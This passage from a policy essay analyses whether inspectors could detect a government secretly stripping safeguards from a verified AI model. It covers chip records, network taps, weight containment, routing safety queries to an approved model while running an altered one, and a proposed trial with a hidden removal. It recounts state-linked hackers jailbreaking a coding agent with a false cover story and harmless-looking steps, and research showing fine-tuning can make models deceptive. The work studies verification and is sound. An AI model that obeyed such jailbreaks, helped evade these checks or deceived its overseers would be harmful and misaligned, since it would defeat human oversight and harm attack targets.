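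1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%

With five people, it is about 5%. Inspectors would reach the 20% from the earlier example only if at least 23 people knew.

The prospects for detection are better than these figures suggest. Five people would also produce a 20% risk of exposure if each had a 4.4% chance of revealing the secret, and a good reporting programme might raise the chance that far. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office controlled by the inspectors, always for the same length of time, so that nobody can tell who reported something. Inspectors could also offer rewards or asylum. The five engineers would rarely be the only people who knew, since others would order the removal or use the altered model. Twenty scientists who worked with the model every day would bring the number who knew to 25.

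However, the government chooses who takes part. It can pick its most loyal people, watch them closely, and tell the scientists that the model is authorised. AI agents may also take over more of the engineering, so fewer people would need to know.

Intelligence agencies can work without the other government's permission, and Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But to detect a small modification, they would probably have to find out about the order to make it or the people involved. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that states can observe each other's broad activities from outside, such as investment in chips and power supplies, but cannot reliably learn what the chips compute.

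### Records made by the chips and the network

Security features in the chips are the most promising layer of verification for small jobs because they could record a half-hour job just as they would a three-month one. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, listing the model, data and code the chip used, and keep a count of the certificates so that inspectors would notice if one went missing.

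This works only if the government can't defeat the security features, and the record so far is poor. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and a competitor's secure computing technologies. Designers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The approved software would also have to recognise a model disguised as other data.

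Network taps avoid some of these problems because inspectors could add them to existing equipment and design them for security from the start. But recording everything that passed through a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors would have to keep only a sample or analyse the data as it passed.

Small jobs are particularly hard to detect with taps. A job that fits on one chip sends little to other chips once the model and training data are loaded, so inspectors might have to recognise the loading itself. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which could pass through a 100-gigabyte-per-second connection in under two seconds. Taps on individual chips would reveal more than taps between servers, but engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the hardware to add them.

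### Keeping every copy of the weights contained

Chip records and network taps might be more useful for guarding the weights than for spotting a short fine-tuning job. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could verify that a model stays "highly contained". The developer would encrypt every copy of the weights, and only chips with the required security features could decrypt them. Anyone fine-tuning the model would have to use those chips, which would record the job, and inspectors could then test the altered version.

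Inspectors would then need to account only for the chips that could read this model, rather than for every half-hour of chip time in the country. That might be feasible with a few thousand such chips in a handful of buildings. Of the approaches in the six layers, only this one seems suited to a violation this small.

The encryption system would have to be in place before the developer trained the model. Otherwise, somebody could have kept an unencrypted copy, and three drives are much easier to hide than a data centre. Inspectors can't rule out such a copy by examining the encrypted ones. The safest course would be to encrypt the weights throughout training, so that a readable copy never existed outside the protected chips. Even then, containment works only for models whose weights nobody has published.

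As with the locked chips discussed earlier, a government might need to compromise only one chip to extract the weights, and it could keep using an altered copy after inspectors had repaired the flaw. Containment therefore requires security features that a capable government cannot break even once. Baker and colleagues say only that their two most transparent layers "might" verify rules on small-scale use.

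### Checking that the running model is the approved one

Inspectors can do much better at confirming that a declared service runs the verified snapshot, the exact version they tested. The government would keep a record of the service's inputs and outputs, and inspectors would re-run a random sample through the snapshot on chips they trusted. If an altered model had produced one answer in 1,000 and re-running always revealed the difference, a sample of 3,000 answers would include at least one of them with a probability of

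1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

An unaltered model can give different outputs to the same question, which complicates detection. Chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, and some models handle a question differently depending on which others arrive at the same time. Baker and colleagues think developers can remove these differences at fairly low cost, for example by using whole-number arithmetic, recording the random choices and re-running the same questions together.

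A dishonest government could also write code that sent safety questions to the approved model and everything else to an altered one. To detect this, inspectors would have to examine the code and compare the model's intermediate calculations, as well as its answers, with those of the approved model. They might also confirm that the approved weights fill most of the chips' memory, leaving no room for a second large model. That would not rule out a small add-on such as Volkov's alteration, which fitted in under 100 megabytes, about 0.1% of one H100's memory.

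Like the hash check described earlier, re-running answers cannot detect a copy on a separate machine, which need not contain AI chips. According to Baker and colleagues, 100 high-end gaming cards have about the same computing power as 33 H100s, so three cards roughly match one H100 in speed, though not necessarily in memory. To rule out violations on that scale, inspectors would have to track equipment that shops sell to the public. Baker and colleagues limited their methods to large-scale use partly to avoid this kind of intrusion.

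### Limits on further training

Another approach is to limit how much anyone may train an existing model, so that any fine-tuning run above a certain size would be a violation, even if it were harmless. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or their verification. Four of them set compute thresholds, with bans on whole training runs starting between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Only one, MIRI's draft treaty, sets a limit on further training of a finished model, the 10²³ FLOP mentioned earlier.

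MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also sets a lower threshold of 10²² FLOP for supervision. A government planning a training run above that threshold would have to report it in advance, open its training code and data to review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft requires no approval or oversight for smaller runs.

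At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10²² FLOP is about 6,900 chip-hours. The most compute-intensive attack on a filtered model used at most 34 chip-hours, about one two-hundredth of that, so a government would not have to report it. MIRI's draft does not require reports of such small runs because it is meant to stop governments from building superintelligence, which would take far more compute.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. To cover Volkov's safeguard removal, the threshold for supervision would have to fall by a factor of more than 10,000, to below about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Companies would then need foreign inspectors' approval for much ordinary fine-tuning. A government could still ignore the rule on a cluster of up to 16 H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored. Sixteen H100s provide 384 chip-hours a day, enough for about 11 of the heaviest attacks on a filtered model.

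Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about detailed rules. They conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Governments would have to install purpose-built verification hardware in their data centres and set up a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks.

They also make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small sites too. If verification hardware recorded every job at those sites, it could reveal the removal of safeguards as well as a large training run. But removing safeguards would be harder to detect, because it takes only a few chips in one place, while a large run needs many sites, any of which might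 reveal it. The five-year estimate concerns data centres, so it doesn't show that inspectors could find those chips in an ordinary office.

Inspectors would have an even harder job if a government put the altered model into a weapon. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons even after five years, partly because governments will not let rivals examine their weapons closely.

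### A trial with a hidden removal

The best test would be to secretly remove a model's safeguards and have inspectors look for the change. Baker and colleagues already recommend that expert teams attack proposed verification systems before governments pay to install them widely. They suggest an international competition or a test by intelligence agencies.

To test this, one team would play the government. It would have several thousand chips doing ordinary work, a model that the inspectors had approved, and a few extra chips that the inspectors didn't know about. In half of the test periods, chosen at random, the team would remove the model's safeguards, using any method and location it liked. In the other half, it would do nothing forbidden. The inspectors would use every available layer of verification and decide after each period whether the team had removed the safeguards.

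The periods with no removal matter because they make it possible to measure how often inspectors make false accusations. Inspectors who raised the alarm every time would detect every removal, so their detection rate means little without the rate of false accusations. False accusations also weaken deterrence.

A fairly short trial could be informative. Inspectors with a 20% chance of finding each removal would miss 14 in a row only about 4% of the time, so 14 straight misses would be good evidence that their real chance was below 20%. If they found most of the removals with few false alarms, the case for relying on detection would be much stronger. The organisers should report results separately for declared and hidden chips, since a real government would use whichever made detection less likely.

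A second stage should let the team use the altered model for a year, with a realistic number of scientists and officials who know about the change. Using the model gives inspectors more chances to detect it than the half-hour alteration does, and a government that never uses the model gains little from altering it.

Such a trial would test the equipment better than it would test whether employees would report a violation, because employees in an exercise have no real crime to report and no prison sentence to fear for reporting it. The organisers could partly make up for this by offering a large reward to any team member who secretly tipped off the inspectors, and by letting the team's leaders choose and watch their own staff.

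## Which governments and groups would modify a verified model, and why

If inspectors would probably miss a small modification, much depends on who would want to make one. In the earlier formula for deterrence, *B* is what a government gains from an undetected violation. That is less than the full worth of an altered model if the government can get something nearly as good without breaking its promise:

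*B* = *V*ₐ − *V*ₛ

Here *V*ₐ is the value of the altered model to the government, and *V*ₛ is the value of the best substitute the agreement allows.

In the earlier example, an altered model was worth $1 billion, getting caught cost $4 billion, and a 20% chance of detection was enough to deter the government. A permitted substitute worth $950 million would cut *B* to $50 million and the chance of detection needed for deterrence to about 1.2%. Raising the removal cost to $10 million lowered that chance only to 19.8%.

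### Versions that refuse less

American agencies already have substitutes of this kind. Anthropic built the Claude Gov models with feedback from US national security customers, and advertises that they "refuse less" when they handle classified information. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, while Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt. The monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the remaining prohibitions.

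The same order describes how, in 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The agency could complain to the supplier, so nobody had to attack a safeguard.

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5, the public version, uses classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests) to send most questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted, available to a small group of security organisations that Anthropic is expanding in consultation with the US government. If the two have identical weights, as the description suggests, they would also have the same hash. An inspector who checked only the weights could approve Fable while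 the government being inspected ran Mythos, so an agreement about refusals would have to cover the classifiers as well.

OpenAI has similar arrangements. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government was among the few testers with full access to the hacking capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model. Governments can also apply, through a separate form, to join Daybreak, an OpenAI cybersecurity programme whose approved users get fewer refusals. Approval isn't automatic, and some safeguards can still apply in the highest tier.

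In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the first threat. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

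Two courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but said the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13, and Foretek reported on November 18 that the administration opposed it (*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

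The limits in dispute were terms in a contract, so the Pentagon could not have removed them by retraining Claude. It could change supplier or threaten to compel its existing one. But the case suggests that *V*ₐ can be large. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon was concerned that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations, and the appeals court found this concern reasonable. A defence ministry that worries about a company's refusals would presumably worry at least as much about refusals that a rival had asked for in a treaty.

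### A government with its own frontier developers

The governments that can spend the most on removing safeguards are also the least likely to need to. They can ask a domestic company for a less restricted version of the model, or have it train a new one that never learned to refuse. They could also keep a copy from before the safety training. Storing that copy costs a few hundred dollars, even for a model as large as Kimi K3. Tamper resistance that a developer adds late in training therefore can't raise the cost of an unrestricted model above that amount, unless inspectors have watched the training from the start. This limit doesn't apply to filtering the training data, because the early copy would also lack the filtered knowledge.

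The wording of the agreement determines whether these options count as substitutes. If it covers only the verified snapshot, they are all allowed, and the government has almost no reason to touch the snapshot. If it forbids every unrestricted model, *V*ₛ may be close to zero and *B* close to the full worth of an altered model. The government would then be choosing between violations, and using an old copy or doing a short fine-tuning run would be much cheaper and easier to hide than training a new model.

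The risk of exposure and the rival's likely response are the main restraints on such a government. Domestic institutions may also restrain it. Anthropic publicly refused a demand and took the government to court, and a dispute like that would alert a treaty partner to the demand. A government that gave the order in secret, or to a more willing company, would avoid that publicity.

### Governments without an equal model

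A government that can't train a comparable model has more to gain from someone else's. But if that model is hosted abroad, the government has no weights to fine-tune and must get past the refusals and account checks like any other outsider.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a case that seems to show state-linked hackers in this position. A group it called GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese state sponsored, had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The operators told the model they worked for a legitimate security company and split the attack into steps that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic discovered the campaign in mid-September and closed the accounts over about ten days.

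The Chinese state-linked group's use of Claude is evidence that safeguards can matter to a state. China has strong developers of open-weight models, and the group could have altered one of those models and run it privately. It instead used an American service that could watch what it did and cut it off, most likely because Claude was better at the job. If so, keeping the best models on a company's servers forces even a state-linked group to accept restrictions, extra work and a risk of discovery.

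The operators may have had other reasons for choosing an American service, such as making the attack harder to trace to China or using a tool they already knew. The claim that the Chinese state was responsible also comes from Anthropic itself. The operators got around the model's refusals with a false story and some patience. Anthropic stopped the campaign by monitoring accounts, which it could do only because the model was on its servers. Neither the refusals nor the monitoring made it more expensive to alter a model that a government already holds.

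A government in this position could also try distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude into competing models in authoritarian countries. Fable 5 passes requests that look like distillation to a weaker model. A distilled model might be somewhat less capable than the original, but its owner would decide what it refuses.

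An altered model is more valuable to a government with a lot of compute. A government with 10,000 high-end chips and no frontier developer could run about 550 compressed copies of Kimi K3, at 18 chips each. It could probably hire people to remove the refusals, and its best substitute for an altered model is whatever unprotected open-weight model is available. Its dependence on other countries may restrain it, because they can stop supplying its chips or hosting better models for it. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating AI chips in fewer places, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments that need to participate in an agreement.

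A government with little compute could rent 18 chips at $3 an hour each and run one copy of the model all year for about $470,000. One copy is enough for a small weapons programme or a team of hackers. Such a government gains less in total than a richer one, but the gain may be large compared with what it had before. It is also more likely to lack the specialists needed to retrain a filtered model.

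### Tolerated groups and private firms

A government might prefer to let a group it tolerates, such as a hacking gang or an armed movement, use the modified model, so that the government could deny responsibility. Inspectors could learn little from the group's own budget about whether it could obtain such a model, because the government could remove the safeguards and pass on the result. A high removal cost restrains such a group only while the government is unwilling to help.

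A government may well be unwilling to give a modified model to a group it sponsors. Once the group has the model, the government can't take it back or control which targets the group chooses, and other governments may hold it responsible. For a deniable operation, the government might do better to let the group use a model on government servers, where it can monitor the work and end the access. An agreement could discourage both kinds of help by treating them as violations by the government itself.

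Private firms mostly want fewer refusals for commercial reasons. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models often refused requests from many cyber defenders. A security firm can apply to OpenAI for Daybreak, and if OpenAI turns it down, it can alter an open-weight model. A firm may also weaken a model's refusals by accident, since Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can have this effect.

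Removal cost matters more to a firm than to a government because a firm has less money at stake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm would earn $2 million from an altered model if undetected and lose $20 million in fines and contracts if caught. A detection chance of about 9.1% would deter the firm if removal cost $200, but about 4.5% would be enough if removal cost $1 million. The firm's own government can also search its offices and question its staff, which foreign inspectors usually can't do.

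A government may not want to look hard for violations by its own firms, especially defence contractors. If it misses one, the other side may find the altered model and assume that the government ordered the change. An agreement would need to let a government report a firm's violation without being blamed for it.

### Removing alignment along with refusals

A government that removes a model's refusals would normally want to keep the model aligned, since it has no use for one that deceives its officials. In a weapons programme, officials might notice such deception too late.

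Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court in Washington worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He later wrote in an opinion that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block work the Pentagon thought necessary. A government with that fear might retrain a model to make it more loyal. The government would see this as better alignment, but its treaty partner might see it as the loss of a safeguard, particularly if the original model would have refused to break the treaty.

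OpenAI's cyber models suggest that a developer can reduce refusals and improve obedience together. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model for finding and testing security flaws, which OpenAI trained to stay within the scope its users set. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that when OpenAI left out its usual safety instructions, the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. These are the company's own figures, and the two models differ in more than their alignment training. OpenAI also had every opportunity to test its work, whereas a government altering a model in secret would have fewer people and perhaps less time.

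The Fable and Mythos release is weaker evidence than it seems that a model stays honest when its safeguards are removed. Anthropic measured a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and expected Fable 5 to be similar, because the underlying model is the same. Switching off a separate filter shouldn't affect a model's honesty, but fine-tuning could, because it changes the weights. Anthropic's measure also counts cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour, whereas a government would want to measure that cooperation separately from honesty.

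The best-known experiment on accidental damage is *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The altered model gave hostile or deceptive answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave far fewer such answers. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

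So removing refusals doesn't have to ruin a model's alignment, at least in a simple case. The danger is greater if a government then trains the model for covert work, such as hiding malicious code in ordinary software, because those examples resemble the ones that damaged alignment. Honest labels in the training data might help. But an engineer can check in an afternoon whether a model still refuses, while finding out whether it has become deceptive may take months and still leave doubt. A government in a hurry is therefore likely to test for refusals and skimp on testing for deception.

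Better tamper resistance could make this worse. If a light fine-tuning run no longer works, a determined government will use a heavier one, which changes more of the model. Some existing attacks on protected models make them considerably less competent, and their honesty may not hold up any better.

### Militarily significant violations

Arms control negotiators have long accepted that they won't catch every violation. In *FMCT Verification*, an essay on a proposed ban on making nuclear weapons material, Ford (2009) describes the standard Paul Nitze set out in the 1980s as a US negotiator on intermediate-range missiles. Under that standard, verification is effective if one side can detect any "militarily significant" violation early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit. James Baker, as Secretary of State, later added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations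 that pose no immediate risk.

Nitze's standard is partly about time. Let *T*_s be the time from the violation until it brings a significant military advantage, *T*_d the time inspectors need to detect it and *T*_r the time the other government needs to respond. The standard requires

*T*_d + *T*_r < *T*_s

Suppose a government alters a model to design a weapon that would take 24 months to build, and its rival would need six months to respond. Inspectors have 18 months. At the 2% monthly chance of detection assumed earlier, they would find the project in that time with a probability of

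1 − 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 30%

A 30% chance of detecting the project would deter the government in the earlier example, but it is well short of Nitze's standard. A defence that delayed the alteration by a month would raise that chance by less than two percentage points. If the government wants the model for a cyberattack it can launch within a week, a rival that needs six months to respond will be too late even if inspectors discover the alteration on the first day.

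The significance of a violation depends on what each side already has. Ford supposed that China had 200 to 300 nuclear weapons and argued that secretly making material for another 30 would not entirely upset the balance, whereas one or two weapons' worth would be very significant in a country that had none. Similarly, one more altered copy changes little if both parties lawfully run versions like Claude Gov, but the first altered copy could matter a great deal if they have given up all such versions. Inspectors would be looking for something no larger in the second case than in the first.

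The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's Cold War study *Verification* found that verification deters militarily significant secret violations but does little against ambiguous readings of a treaty or minor stretching of its limits. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued instead that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that nobody had deterred them. It cited a new intercontinental missile and missile-tracking radars as examples.

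That dispute was about large objects that satellites could photograph. Two governments arguing over an altered model might have no agreed evidence that it existed or of how it had been used. Baker's addition would be even harder to satisfy, because inspectors can't recognise a pattern of small removals if they miss each one. They would have a better chance of detecting large-scale use, or the weapons that resulted from it.

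### Where removal cost changes the answer

The table pairs four purposes an agreement might have with the five kinds of actor. Each cell shows whether a higher removal cost would make that actor much less likely to defeat that purpose. "Filtered knowledge" means that a higher cost would have this effect only if the developer had kept the dangerous material out of training and the actor had no specialists of its own.

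| Purpose | Government with frontier developers | Government with much compute but no such developer | Government with little compute | Tolerated group | Private firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping capability | No | No | No | No | No |
| Limiting state use | No | Filtered knowledge | Filtered knowledge | No, if a government helps | No, if it works for the government |
| Preventing loss of control | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
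| Preventing spread | No | Filtered knowledge | Filtered knowledge | **Yes**, unless a government helps | **Yes**, mainly for small firms |

A cap on capability limits what a model can do, which refusals mostly hide. Inspectors enforcing a cap should therefore test a model with its refusals removed, so the cost of removing them doesn't matter. Scher and Thiergart work through three example goals for an agreement, and two of them, locating AI chips and confirming that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, don't involve refusals.

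An agreement that limits what states themselves do with AI, such as a ban on using it to design certain weapons, depends most on the model's refusals and benefits least from raising the cost of removing safeguards. It is also the one kind of agreement that isn't helped by permitting governments to use a less restricted version, because that version would allow what the parties had agreed to give up.

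A higher cost of removing safeguards would have mixed effects on the risk of loss of control, meaning that a model acts against its own operator and can't be stopped. There would be fewer careless alterations, but each one that went ahead would involve heavier retraining. Permitted substitutes could reduce the risk. A government that can openly get a well-tested version with fewer refusals has less reason to make a badly tested one in secret. Its rival is also safer if the secret model would have escaped its owner's control.

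The two clear cases both concern spread to actors that must pay for removal themselves, and both depend on nobody publishing an altered copy. A frontier government gets a "No" in that row because it can afford any likely price, but its decisions still affect the others. If it lets its companies publish weights that are cheap to alter, or if thieves steal an unrestricted version from it, a tolerated group or a small firm can get the model while paying little for removal.
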